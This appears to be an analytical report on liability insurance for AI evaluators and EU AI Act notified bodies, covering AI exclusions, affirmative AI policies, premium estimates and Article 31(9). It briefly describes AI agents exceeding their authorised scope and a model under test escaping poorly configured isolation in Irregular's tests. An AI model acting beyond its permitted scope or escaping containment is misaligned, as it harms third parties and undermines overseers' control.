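Courts interpret exclusions narrowly and, if the wording is ambiguous, against the insurer that drafted it. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* adds that insurers must use clear language, which courts read as an ordinary person would. A court that found both readings of "use" reasonable should therefore choose the evaluator's. But that would not be enough to defeat the exclusion, because the insurer can also rely on the developer's deployment and the criminal's use, where the meaning is much clearer.

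The rule is also hard to reconcile with the broad reading of "arising out of". Crawford reports both and does not say which would prevail in an AI case. According to Policyholder Pulse, courts have refused to apply such phrases to every claim with a remote connection to the excluded conduct, and have found cover where the injury could have happened without that conduct. This would help the policyholder after a misdirected email, but much less in the hospital case if the group proved that the criminal could not have carried out the attack without the model.

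Evaluators may do better arguing that an exclusion cannot make the cover they bought worthless. Courts often refuse to read an exclusion so broadly that it "swallows" the policy, because that would defeat the customer's reasonable expectations. *AI Exclusions* (Harrington, 2026) illustrates the problem by replacing "Artificial Intelligence" in Berkley's text with "computers", which would leave hardly any business with useful cover.

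The point is stronger for an organisation that only evaluates AI. If its policy describes the insured service as "evaluation of AI models" but excludes claims arising out of AI, the insurer has taken a premium for a service and excluded nearly every claim the service could produce. In a copyright case that Mondaq describes, the court narrowed an exclusion partly by considering the business risks for which a real estate agent buys insurance. An evaluator would want a court to consider its own business risks in the same way.

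The insurer could answer that the evaluator accepted an exclusion with "absolute" in its name, and that the policy still covers claims over ordinary matters, such as a late report. That answer would be more convincing against a large consulting firm that evaluates AI as a sideline, because the exclusion would leave most of the firm's cover intact. A specialist evaluator therefore has a better argument than such a firm, but would lose far more if the argument failed.

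An insurer may have to cover a policyholder's legal fees even if an AI exclusion applies to part of the lawsuit. Where a policy obliges the insurer to defend, the insurer must generally defend an entire lawsuit if any part of it might be covered. If a developer sued an evaluator over a mistaken finding and a missed deadline unrelated to AI, the insurer could have to defend both claims, even if it later refused to pay damages for the finding.

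No court is known to have ruled on how Berkley's exclusion or the ISO forms apply. In July 2026 Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that there was no bellwether case yet. She expects the first disputes to involve errors and omissions and directors' and officers' policies. The law firm Haynes Boone (2026) calls AI exclusions "new and untested" and advises policyholders to examine any refusal to pay. The general rules come from cases about other exclusions and vary between states.

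### When the exclusion arrives at renewal

A company with several years of occurrence-based general liability cover can claim under an older policy that lacks an AI exclusion. It can also argue that the insurer's decision to add an exclusion later shows that the older policy covered AI losses.

Evaluators' professional policies are usually claims-made, so accepting an AI exclusion at renewal could remove cover for years of past evaluations as well as for new ones, except for problems the evaluator had already reported under the old policy.

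An evaluator can try to negotiate the exclusion's wording before renewing its policy. Jones Day suggests deleting phrases such as "arising out of", defining "use", and adding exceptions for traditional risks such as negligence. The evaluator could also ask for an exception covering the evaluation services named in its policy, and ask the insurer to replace "by any person or entity" with "by the insured". Haynes Boone notes that success depends partly on how important the customer is to the insurer, so a small nonprofit may have little influence. The alternative is to buy a policy that expressly covers AI losses.

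### How many insurers have these exclusions

The most widely repeated count is 2,369 AI exclusions in 49 states by mid-2026. It comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, which searched the forms that insurers had filed with state regulators up to 31 July. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records for generative AI exclusions, of which 2,369 were in force. The count is by state, so an insurer that filed one form in 40 states would presumably appear 40 times. The number of insurers is much smaller. More than 60 filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS.

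Bloomberg Law describes the 2,369 records as general liability filings, but Trades Coverage's search also included umbrella policies (which pay above the limits of other policies), small-business packages and some errors and omissions policies. The total therefore cannot be used to count the professional policies that exclude AI.

The best-known count also leaves out non-admitted insurers, which specialise in unusual risks and generally do not need state approval for their policy forms. A frontier evaluator is an unusual risk and may well buy its professional cover from one of them, so the count could miss the policies that matter most to evaluators.

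In April 2026 The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damages. PYMNTS says the requests concerned general liability policies and came from insurers including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland. PYMNTS does not give the number of requests.

Insuraviews found a much lower approval rate for filings made between 1 January and 21 April 2026. Regulators had approved just over 41% of generative AI exclusions and rejected less than 1%, according to Big “I”. Many of the rest may have been awaiting a decision, which would explain much of the gap. On either set of figures, regulators seem to reject exclusions rarely. Their reasons for doing so included overly broad language and missing or inadequate definitions.

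Approval allows an insurer to use a form but does not require it to. Insurers often file exclusions to keep their options open, then attach them to selected customers' policies. According to CSIS, AIG obtained permission for an AI exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies AI risk data to underwriters, also distinguishes approval from use in her interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). But she believes many companies have already lost cover without realising it.

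Nobody has published a reliable count of the policies that contain these exclusions. Lam told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting Verisk's forms. Bloomberg Law later described the rollout as "limited". A founder of Testudo had predicted that 95% of insurers would use the forms immediately, but his company sells cover for what they exclude. Insurers have a commercial reason not to use the forms, since a customer may leave for a rival whose policy has no exclusion.

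The evidence for professional liability is thinner still. Of about 13,900 exclusion filings counted by Insuraviews, only 342 were for professional liability, compared with 2,389 for general liability and 5,498 for umbrella and excess policies. Those totals include exclusions for chemicals, war and other risks, so the number concerning AI must be lower. Even so, a single endorsement like Berkley's could remove most of an evaluator's cover. An evaluator also has to read more than the endorsements, because Fenwick warns that insurers may narrow AI cover through revised definitions and application questions without adding anything labelled an AI exclusion.

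## Whether insurers will cover an evaluator's judgment

An evaluator whose professional policy excludes AI could look for affirmative AI cover, which expressly covers AI losses. Several insurers now sell it to companies that build or use AI systems. But an evaluator sells judgments about other companies' systems, so its insurer has to estimate how often those judgments will be wrong and how much each mistake will cost.

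### Affirmative AI policies on sale

Munich Re, a German insurer and reinsurer, has sold the oldest of these products, aiSure, since 2018. A developer guarantees its customers that a model will perform to a stated level, and Munich Re covers what the developer owes them if the model falls short. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, contrast this with open-ended liability cover, because the insurer covers only a promise written in a contract. Munich Re's customers include both companies that design models and those that use them, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026).

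Armilla, a specialist agency, sells policies for insurers in the Lloyd's of London market. Its *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* lists six insured events: model errors, harmful outputs such as defamation, mistakes by AI agents, leaks of private data through outputs, damage to other people's property, and regulatory investigations. Armilla tests a model before insuring it. Many insurers of AI risks rely on simulated tests, and Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* likens the result to an audit.

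Testudo, also affiliated with Lloyd's, insures companies against third-party claims over the output of generative AI they deploy. The policy pays legal costs and damages, according to Atrium, one of the insurers that carry the risk.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies an AI agent against its own standard, AIUC-1, and then arranges insurance for the vendor and its customers. Agents that do better in the audit get better terms, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025). A former Anthropic employee leads the company, and one of Anthropic's founders is an investor, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. AIUC's first policy of this kind covers ElevenLabs' voice agents, which had to pass more than 5,000 adversarial simulations, according to the company's *ElevenLabs secures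 first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026).

Counterpart and Cowbell sell to smaller businesses. Counterpart adds AI cover to an existing professional liability policy. Insurance Innovation Reporter's *Counterpart Expands AI Coverage in Liability Products* gives examples of what this covers, including errors introduced by generative AI, biased hiring decisions and misclassifications in AI-assisted risk assessments.

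Cowbell plans to offer a separate AI liability policy from January 2027. It will pay for an "AI Incident", which includes an AI agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or producing unsafe output. According to National Law Review, the policy can cover claims for bodily injury and property damage as well as the customer's own losses. Cowbell already sells larger organisations a cyber policy, Prime One, that expressly covers some AI incidents.

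| Seller | Intended buyer | Highest published limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Makers and users of AI models | $50 million | Hindustan Times |
| Armilla | Makers and users of AI systems | $25 million per customer, $5 million per model | Armilla |
| Testudo | Companies that deploy generative AI | $9.25 million per customer | Atrium |
| AIUC | Vendors of AI agents and their customers | $50 million | Coverager |
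| Counterpart | Small businesses that use AI tools | Not given | Insurance Innovation Reporter |
| Cowbell, AI liability policy | Small and mid-sized US users of AI agents | Not given | National Law Review |
| Cowbell, Prime One | Larger organisations | $10 million | Cowbell |

### Cover for judging someone else's system

None of these sellers describes its policy as covering firms that judge another company's AI. Leung and colleagues catalogued 26 insurance products and exclusions, 14 of them affirmative, and listed none designed for evaluators. No policy written for AI auditors, testing laboratories or red-teamers (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses) is publicly known, although a broker may have arranged one privately.

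The terms of existing policies could be awkward for an evaluator. According to Bloomberg Law, some affirmative policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, while others exclude "black-box" systems that the insured cannot explain. An evaluator would need the developer's permission to declare a secret, unreleased model. The exclusion could also rule out its work, since it tests models partly because nobody can fully explain them.

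The evaluator would then have to show that its claim fits the insured event. In the hospital example, the hospital group complains that the evaluator tested a model carelessly, whereas an AI policy usually insures against what a model does in the policyholder's own products or operations. An evaluator with two policies could even end up arguing that the claim arose from human error, to avoid an AI exclusion in its professional policy, while also arguing that it arose from the model, to collect under its AI policy.

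Armilla and the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer divide these risks between two policies that they sell together. Chaucer's cyber and technology policy is the first to cover liability for technology services. Armilla's policy covers losses from a model's behaviour where no cyber event has occurred. A false clearance looks more like a faulty service than a faulty model, so the customer would naturally claim on Chaucer's policy, despite having also bought AI cover.

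Counterpart's product comes closest to what an evaluator needs, because it is based on professional liability insurance. If an evaluator used a language model to grade test answers and it graded some wrongly, the AI cover might apply. But this would protect the evaluator only as a user of AI. Counterpart has not said publicly whether it would insure a firm whose whole business is testing other people's models.

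Affirmative cover for developers could also expose evaluators to claims from the developers' insurers. The certification firm Schellman was the first authorised to audit AI agents against the AIUC-1 standard. If an auditor carelessly passes an agent that later causes a loss, the vendor's insurer could pay the claim and then try to recover the money from the auditor, unless it had agreed not to. AIUC has published nothing to suggest that the vendor's policy also protects the auditor, which would need its own insurance.

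### What an underwriter lacks

Evaluators will probably find cover more easily in the ordinary market. Aon, an insurance broker, estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are still under silent cover, according to Hindustan Times. Joerg Proeve, a consultant to insurers, writes in *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* (Insurance Thought Leadership) that sellers of standard technology errors and omissions policies base the premium on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, and do not examine how a model behaves.

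A small evaluator with no past claims may be able to buy a policy at about the same price as a payroll software company. But an underwriter who looked closely at the evaluator's work would have little information for judging the risk.

Insurers most obviously lack a claims history. Liability claims over AI are still rare, and Proeve calls Testudo's collection of AI lawsuits thin. Those lawsuits mostly concern what AI systems did, and no claim against a frontier evaluator is publicly known yet. Armilla has used more than 500 evaluations of AI systems to inform its underwriting. Those evaluations may help it price the risk that a system fails, but an insurer of evaluators would need to know how often such evaluations had missed something.

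Capability testing also has no accepted standard of care. When a client sues an accountant, a court can compare the accountant's work with published auditing rules. No comparable rule sets how many days an evaluator should spend looking for a dangerous ability, or how hard it must try to elicit one. The lack of a standard might make it harder for a claimant to prove negligence, but it might also lead a court to decide, with hindsight, that an evaluator should have found whatever it missed. The underwriter cannot tell which effect will be stronger.

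AIUC-1 may become a reference point for business agents. It defines a set of requirements that an agent passes or fails, and a court could check whether the auditor applied them. An evaluator of a frontier model has the more open-ended task of finding out the worst the model can do.

Testing methods are also unstable. Proeve notes that a model's hallucination rate, or how often it invents facts, changes with the test set, the evaluator, the model version and the setting in which people use it. He quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which wrote in a June 2026 report that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting". Both were discussing insurance for AI systems, but the problem is worse for evaluators. An underwriter can learn something about a developer's risk by commissioning a test of its model. To price an evaluator's risk, the underwriter must know how often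 the test itself is wrong, and an ability the test missed may be discovered only after somebody has used it.

Finally, the losses may be correlated. Leung and colleagues apply six criteria of insurability, two of which are that losses are independent and that the insurer can bound the largest one. They judge that ordinary hallucination claims meet all six, but that the failure of a widely used model would not meet those two because it could harm many insured companies at once.

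Evaluators similarly share tools and targets. One of Irregular's test scenarios led to incidents at several developers. If one insurer covered three evaluators that all cleared the same dangerous model, it could face three claims from one event. Insuring more evaluators would then spread the risk much less than insuring more architects.

### Why an insurer might still agree

A policy limit solves part of the problem, because an insurer that can tolerate losing the full limit can sell a small policy without knowing how bad the worst disaster might be. A contractual cap on liability can reduce claims by the developer, which is the most likely claimant for many everyday mistakes.

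An evaluator can also make itself easier to insure by limiting the claims in its reports. "This version did not show the ability in these tests" gives a developer or a victim less to rely on than "this model is safe". A victim may also struggle to prove that a better report would have prevented the harm, since the developer might have released the model anyway.

Insurers also have long experience covering people who inspect other companies' work. Exemplar Global's *Liability Insurance* describes general and professional liability cover that the organisation has arranged for its certified auditors in the United States and Australia. Sumerra, which handles applications from verifiers who check facilities, requires independent verifiers to have at least $1 million of professional liability cover, which suggests that ordinary verifiers can buy it.

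These examples show that insurers will cover professional judgment, including a judgment that somebody else's operation meets a standard. They are weaker evidence that insurers will cover frontier AI evaluations. An insurer can more easily assess an auditor who works from a checklist than an evaluator who must decide what to look for, and a bad inspection seldom affects as many people as a bad evaluation of a popular AI model could. The examples should be more relevant to notified bodies, which check products against legal requirements.

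### What 100 engagements without a claim reveal

A simple price formula shows how much depends on the missing information:

premium = expected covered loss ÷ target loss ratio

The expected covered loss is the chance of a claim multiplied by the average amount the insurer would pay after applying the retention and limit. The target loss ratio is the share of premiums the insurer plans to spend on claims. If the ratio is 60%, the other 40% goes to expenses and profit.

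If an evaluator has completed 100 independent engagements without a claim, that record rules out only claim rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. At a 3% rate, the chance of seeing no claims in 100 engagements would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

A very cautious insurer might use that upper bound and assume every claim would exhaust a $5 million limit. The expected loss is then 3% of $5 million, or $150,000 per engagement. Dividing by 60% gives a premium of $250,000.

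Few evaluators could afford this. If an evaluator took on 20 engagements a year under a single annual limit of $5 million, the same assumptions would imply a 46% chance of at least one claim and an annual premium of about $3.8 million, which no sensible buyer would pay for that much cover.

An insurer might charge far less, because 3% is the highest rate compatible with the record at that level of confidence. It is not the most likely rate. Most professional claims may also settle for much less than the limit. The premium changes dramatically with these two assumptions:

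| Claim rate per engagement | Average payment by insurer | Expected loss | Premium at a 60% loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $5 million | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| 1% | $5 million | $50,000 | $83,000 |
| 1% | $1 million | $10,000 | $17,000 |
| 0.3% | $500,000 | $1,500 | $2,500 |

All four rows are hypothetical and consistent with a record of 100 engagements without a claim. An insurer that charged $2,500 would be relying on other evidence, presumably its experience with consultants, software testers or certification firms. It would be assuming that evaluators face claims about as rarely as those businesses do, and that most claims will involve modest settlements and legal bills. If it were wrong, it would need the premiums from 2,000 such engagements to pay one claim for the full limit, before covering its own expenses.

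An insurer might risk mispricing an evaluator's policy if evaluators made up a tiny part of its business. An insurer with thousands of other professional customers can survive a badly priced $5 million policy. It could not safely take the same risk with a large group of evaluators that share methods.

The calculation also assumes that the 100 engagements are independent and that any claims from them would have arrived by now. Suppose the evaluator used ten versions of its test software, each for ten engagements, and any fault in a version would affect all ten engagements that used it. The record then amounts to ten observations, and the upper bound on the chance that a version causes claims rises to about 26%. A model cleared last month has also had little time to cause harm. Under a claims-made policy, the insurer that covers the evaluator next year may have to pay any resulting claims.

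### Routine errors, missed capabilities and harm during tests

Routine errors, such as a leaked launch date, a late report or a spreadsheet mistake, are the easiest to insure because they resemble any other consultant's errors and the client's contract can cap much of the loss. An evaluator should be able to find a professional policy that covers them, unless the insurer adds a broad AI exclusion. A policy could plausibly cover a false alarm too, depending on how it treats a client's lost profits.

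**Missed dangerous capabilities** are much harder to insure. An insurer may offer a small amount of cover for a missed cyber capability that causes financial loss, especially if it expects to pay mostly legal fees. It has less reason to accept the risk when the likely harm is injury or death. Armilla, which specialises in AI insurance, avoids medical diagnostics and mental health applications. An evaluator that tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon needs cover for a rarer but far larger loss, which some ordinary policies already exclude.

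**Harm during tests** falls between the two. An underwriter cannot easily check whether an evaluator has found every dangerous ability, but it can check whether a test environment has a route to the internet. Cyber insurers have also had to check security controls. Proeve recalls that applicants used to say they had multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, when about half had not deployed it properly. Insurers began to verify the answers after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021. An insurer that asks an evaluator about its isolation controls would have good reason to inspect them too, because Irregular's staff had not set theirs up as intended.

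Some of the new AI policies describe this kind of accident quite closely. Cowbell's definition of an AI Incident includes a tool that exceeds its authorised scope or fails to stay within established controls (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). But Cowbell sells to businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, and it might object that an evaluator told the model to attack something. Under the arrangement between Chaucer and Armilla, a model's intrusion into another company's computers would probably count as a cyber event and fall outside Armilla's part. An evaluator that runs cyberattack tests would be wise to have its insurer confirm in the policy that it covers intrusions by a model under test.

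## The EU AI Act's insurance requirement for notified bodies

Unlike evaluators of frontier models, notified bodies must carry insurance. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31* gives the current text, which requires them in paragraph 9 to take out "appropriate liability insurance for their conformity assessment activities" unless their member state has assumed the liability under national law or is itself directly responsible for the assessment.

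A notified body must buy insurance to meet this requirement, and cannot rely on money held in reserve. The policy must cover conformity assessment, not just the body's offices or data. It must also be "appropriate", which the Act does not define. EU lawmakers seem to have chosen the word deliberately, since their 2008 template for product laws, Decision 768/2008, requires "liability insurance" without any adjective. A national authority can therefore argue that it must judge how good a policy is, not just check that one exists.

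Under the exemptions, the state takes the place of an insurer. The clearest case is biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities. When such a system needs an outside assessment, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, according to the text of Article 43 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A person harmed by a careless assessment would then have to claim against the state, under that country's rules for claims against public authorities.

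### Which AI systems need a notified body

Most high-risk AI systems never go to a notified body. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) describe the assessment routes in Article 43. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence of certification firms.

A provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) may assess a biometric system itself if it has fully applied either common specifications or harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU accepts as a way to comply. Otherwise it must use a notified body. The standards are late, so many providers of biometric systems may have to use a notified body at first. For the other sensitive uses the Act lists, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems without a notified body.

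AI in regulated products follows a different route. It counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself the product, and the product's own EU law requires an outside assessment. Medical devices and lifts are examples. The notified body that assesses the product also assesses the AI. Jacobs and colleagues object that this approach relies on risk categories written before anyone considered AI, so it can miss a product that became dangerous only when its maker added AI. They also point out that most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment, even in the higher risk classes. No insured notified body will have checked the AI in those devices.

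The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, narrowed this route. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Manufacturers that can avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards can still do so, provided they also apply standards or common specifications covering the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. The Omnibus also moved machinery into a group of products, including vehicles and aircraft, whose AI will be regulated mainly through laws specific to those products.

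| What is assessed | Who assesses it | Does Article 31(9) require insurance? |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system, standards not fully applied | Notified body | Yes |
| Biometric system, standards fully applied | Provider or notified body, as the provider chooses | Only if it chooses a notified body |
| Biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities, if it needs outside assessment | Public market surveillance authority | No, because the state does the assessment |
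| AI for hiring, education or credit scoring | Provider | No |
| AI in a medical device that needs outside assessment | Notified body | Yes, once the body is designated under the Act |
| AI in machinery, vehicles or aircraft | Depends on the product's own law | No, though that law may require insurance |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | Developer, outside evaluators and the AI Office | No |

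### Why evaluators of general-purpose models are outside the requirement

The last row follows from the definition of "conformity assessment", which, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 31*, means demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. The rules for general-purpose models are in Chapter V, so an evaluator that tests whether such a model can help someone make a biological weapon is not carrying out a conformity assessment.

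General-purpose models also have a different supervisor, the European Commission's AI Office. It can demand technical documents from developers, run its own evaluations and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. They may hire outside evaluators, but the insurance requirement in Article 31(9) doesn't apply to those evaluators.

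Both kinds of work can still apply when a company builds a high-risk system on a frontier model. The Omnibus's list of AI types for which a notified body can be designated includes generative systems based on general-purpose models and "Agentic AI". If a frontier developer sold a biometric system built on its own model, a notified body might have to assess that system. It would check the system against the Act's requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, but would not decide whether the underlying model had crossed a capability threshold.

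In that example, the AI Office would be responsible for the assessment because the same company made the model and the system. The European Parliament and Council require the Commission to entrust such assessments to notified bodies, which act on the Commission's behalf, although the provider pays them directly. These bodies still need insurance, since the exemptions in Article 31(9) mention only member states. An insurer setting a premium would want to know whether someone harmed by a careless assessment should claim against the notified body, the Commission or both, but the new provision does not settle this.

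If an organisation did both conformity assessments and frontier evaluations, Article 31(9) would require it to insure the assessments, but its policy could exclude the evaluations.

### The timetable and the first designations

Article 31 has applied since 2 August 2025. The Omnibus left that date unchanged but postponed most of the law that notified bodies will apply. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The requirements for biometric systems and the other listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

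Notified bodies may not be ready even then. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warns that designation can begin only after the EU and the member states adopt implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices, and Team-NB expects bottlenecks as the deadline approaches.

Accreditation only attests that a body is competent, so certification firms' announcements of it can make designation seem further along than it is. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced in March that it was the first certification body accredited for biometric systems under the Act. The Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for remote biometric systems, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. A notifying authority, the national authority responsible for notified bodies, must still designate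 an accredited body and notify the Commission and the other member states.

DEKRA's announcement therefore doesn't show that any body has been designated. If Team-NB's timetable is right, no medical device bodies will be designated by the end of 2026. Bodies for biometric systems could be designated sooner. The official count is in NANDO, the Commission's public register of notified bodies.

In the meantime, the Omnibus lets bodies already notified under a product law assess the AI in products covered by that law. Authorities must first have checked that these bodies meet four paragraphs of Article 31, which concern independence, conflicts of interest, competence and in-house expertise. This check does not have to include the insurance paragraph. The bodies must apply for designation under the Act by 27 January 2028, 18 months after the Omnibus takes effect.

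The omission probably won't leave many bodies uninsured, because EU product laws usually have their own insurance requirements. But a policy bought for assessing medical devices may exclude AI, and a body could assess AI for months before anyone checked that policy against Article 31(9).

### What "appropriate" leaves open

Suppose a notified body certifies software that looks for tumours in chest scans. The body fails to notice that the provider tested the software on only one make of scanner. The software misses tumours in patients scanned on other makes, and patients in three countries claim a total of €30 million from the notified body.

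Article 31(9) requires "appropriate" liability insurance but does not set a minimum amount. A notified body with a €5 million policy could argue that this limit is appropriate to its modest revenue and that no small firm could afford to insure the worst case. Injured patients would answer that the limit should reflect the harm a faulty certificate can cause. Both readings of "appropriate" are reasonable, and they could lead to very different limits.

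Article 31(9) also does not specify whether defence costs may count against the limit. If they do, an authority that looks only at the policy's stated limit will overestimate how much is left to compensate the patients.

The territory a policy covers also matters, because a certificate from one member state allows a product to be sold throughout the EU. A policy that covers only claims in the notified body's home country would not help patients elsewhere. HCC's specimen policy covers only American and Canadian claims, so it would not help patients anywhere in the EU.

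The duration of cover may be the most serious gap. Under Article 44, a certificate can last up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four years for the other listed uses. Suppose a notified body certifies medical software in 2028 under a claims-made policy, then gives up its designation and stops buying insurance in 2030. If a patient sues in 2032, no insurer will cover the claim unless the body bought tail cover. The insurance requirement in Article 31(9) applies to notified bodies, so an organisation that is no longer one can argue that it doesn't have to insure its past work.

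Article 31(9) doesn't list permitted **exclusions** either. A policy that excludes bodily injury, as Corvus's does, would hardly be appropriate for a body that certifies medical software, since injury is the main harm its mistakes could cause. The same exclusion might matter less to a body that certifies biometric systems. Someone such a system misidentifies as a thief is more likely to be falsely arrested or lose a job than to be injured, so that body should look first for exclusions for discrimination, privacy and wrongful detention.

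Finally, Article 31(9) does not let victims make **direct claims** against the insurer. EU law gives that right to road accident victims, who can claim from the driver's insurer even if the driver has disappeared. If a notified body went bankrupt, victims would depend on national law to claim the insurance money. National law also largely determines whether they can sue the notified body at all, as the litigation over faulty breast implants showed.

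### Where an authority could look for guidance

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires more of a notified body's insurance than the AI Act does. Under Annex VII, the scope and value of the insurance must match the level and geographic extent of the body's activities and the risk profile of the devices it certifies. The insurance must also cover cases in which the body has to withdraw, restrict or suspend a certificate.

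These criteria would resolve some of the questions in the chest scan example. The body would need a higher limit than one that certifies low-risk devices, and its policy would have to cover claims from every country where its work has effects. The provision on withdrawn certificates also matters to providers, because a provider may lose months of sales if a notified body wrongly withdraws its certificate, much as a developer does after a false alarm. But even the Medical Device Regulation does not set a minimum sum.

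A medical device body must meet these criteria anyway under medical device law. For a body that assesses only biometric systems, they are an analogy. Such a body could argue that lawmakers knew the detailed medical device wording when they drafted the AI Act and chose not to copy it. An authority could reply that a policy unrelated to the size, location or risk of a body's work isn't appropriate in any ordinary sense of the word. The authority seems to have the better argument, but it can't use the analogy to determine whether €5 million is enough.

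International standards are less helpful. The association of Europe's accreditation bodies prefers ISO/IEC 17065, which covers firms that certify products, for bodies that assess biometric systems under the Act. It prefers ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers firms that audit management systems, for some assessments of a manufacturer's quality system, including in the radio equipment and recreational craft sectors. Jacobs and colleagues note that these preferences are non-binding expert opinions.

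Both standards require a certification body to have adequate arrangements to cover its liabilities, and give insurance or reserves as examples. ISO/IEC 17021-1 adds that the body must evaluate the risks of its work and cover its liabilities in each field and geographic area where it operates. A wealthy certification firm could therefore satisfy either standard with reserves alone, but not Article 31(9), which requires insurance.

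A body that meets the relevant standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, but only as far as the standard covers them. An authority can treat an accreditation certificate under ISO/IEC 17065 as good evidence of competence, but not as proof that the body has an insurance policy, let alone one that covers AI.

Member states could set a minimum amount of cover in national law, as lawmakers have done for some other professions, so that bodies and insurers know how much is expected. But states might choose different amounts, and Team-NB already expects national implementation to be uneven. A provider can usually choose a notified body anywhere in the EU, so if one state required €1 million of cover and another €10 million, bodies in the first state could charge less. Insurers might also treat the legal minimum as the normal limit, even for bodies that certify dangerous products.

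### From application to monitoring

A certification firm applies to the notifying authority of the member state where it is established, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 29*. It submits an accreditation certificate if it has one. If it doesn't, it must supply all the documents the authority needs to verify the firm's compliance with Article 31, according to springlex's copy of Article 29. In either case, a careful authority would ask for the whole insurance policy, because the one-page summary that insurers often provide gives the limit and the dates but may not mention the exclusions.

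The authority may designate only bodies that satisfy Article 31. A member state can leave the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body, which has long experience checking laboratories and certifiers but may know little about the wording of liability policies. The Commission and other member states then have two weeks to object if the application included an accreditation certificate, or two months if it relied on other documents.

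The Omnibus simplified this procedure for firms that already work under EU product laws. Where a product law provides for it, a firm can submit a single application and undergo one assessment under both that law and the AI Act. A body designated under several product laws needs only one designation under the Act to cover them all. This saves paperwork, but one decision about insurance may then have to cover AI in lifts, toys and medical devices, and a policy that is adequate for one of these may be too small for another.

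The new list of codes should help authorities match each body's insurance to its work. A designation specifies the types of AI that a body may assess, with separate codes for systems that process text, images or sound and for generative AI. To add a type, a body must repeat the application and notification procedures, which gives the authority a chance to ask whether the body's policy covers the new work.

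Subcontracting can extend the insurance requirement to other firms. Under Article 33, a notified body must ensure that its subcontractors meet the requirements of Article 31, which on a literal reading include insurance. If a notified body lacks the skills to attack a generative system and hires a frontier evaluator to do it, the evaluator could therefore need a policy for that job, even if it has no duty to insure its work for frontier developers.

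A notified body remains fully responsible for its subcontractors' work, so it needs a policy that covers their mistakes. Some policies cover only the insured's own staff. After paying a claim, the insurer could seek to recover the money from the subcontracted evaluator that made the mistake.

After designation, the notified body must update its documents whenever relevant changes occur, so that the authority can check that it still complies. Most policies expire each year, so the authority will need evidence of every renewal.

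### What happens to certificates if cover lapses

A notified body that loses its insurance no longer meets Article 31. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 36* requires the notifying authority to investigate without delay and let the body respond. If the authority confirms the problem, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. A body that renewed its policy a week late might face a brief suspension at most, while one that no insurer will cover could lose its designation. The body must inform the providers concerned within 10 days of the decision.

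Its certificates do not automatically become invalid. The conditions depend on what has happened to the designation:

| Designation | When existing certificates remain valid |
|---|---|
| Given up by the body | For up to nine months, if another notified body agrees in writing to take responsibility. It must fully assess the systems within that time before issuing new certificates. |
| Suspended or restricted | If the authority confirms within one month that there is no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and sets a timeline for fixing the problem. Alternatively, if the authority confirms that the body will issue no relevant certificates in the meantime, and either that body or a substitute monitors the existing ones. The provider has three months to confirm a substitute. |
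| Withdrawn | For nine months, if a national authority confirms that there is no such risk and another notified body takes immediate responsibility and completes its assessment within 12 months. The national authority can extend the certificates by three months at a time, up to 12 months in total. |

None of this protects certificates that the body should not have issued, which the authority must require it to suspend or withdraw within a reasonable time. Article 36 does not specify whether a certificate is "unduly issued" only because the body was uninsured on the day it signed. The provider would argue that the body's insurance does not affect whether the provider's system is safe. The authority could answer that the body was not entitled to certify anything while it failed to meet Article 31. If the assessment was sound, the provider's argument seems more convincing, because certificates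 are withdrawn to ensure that systems on the market comply with the law.

These rules protect providers better than victims. If the body that certified the chest scan software loses its insurance in 2029 and another notified body takes over, the software can stay on the market while the new body assesses it. But the new body's policy would normally cover only its own mistakes, not those its predecessor made in 2028. Patients harmed by those earlier mistakes would still have to claim against the first body, which would have no insurance.

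The rules also assume that another notified body is available, which is reasonable if one body loses its cover because of its own poor record. The assumption is much less safe if insurers add AI exclusions across the market, because several bodies could then lose adequate cover in the same year. Their customers would all be looking for replacements among the few bodies still insured.

### Would a policy that excludes AI be enough?

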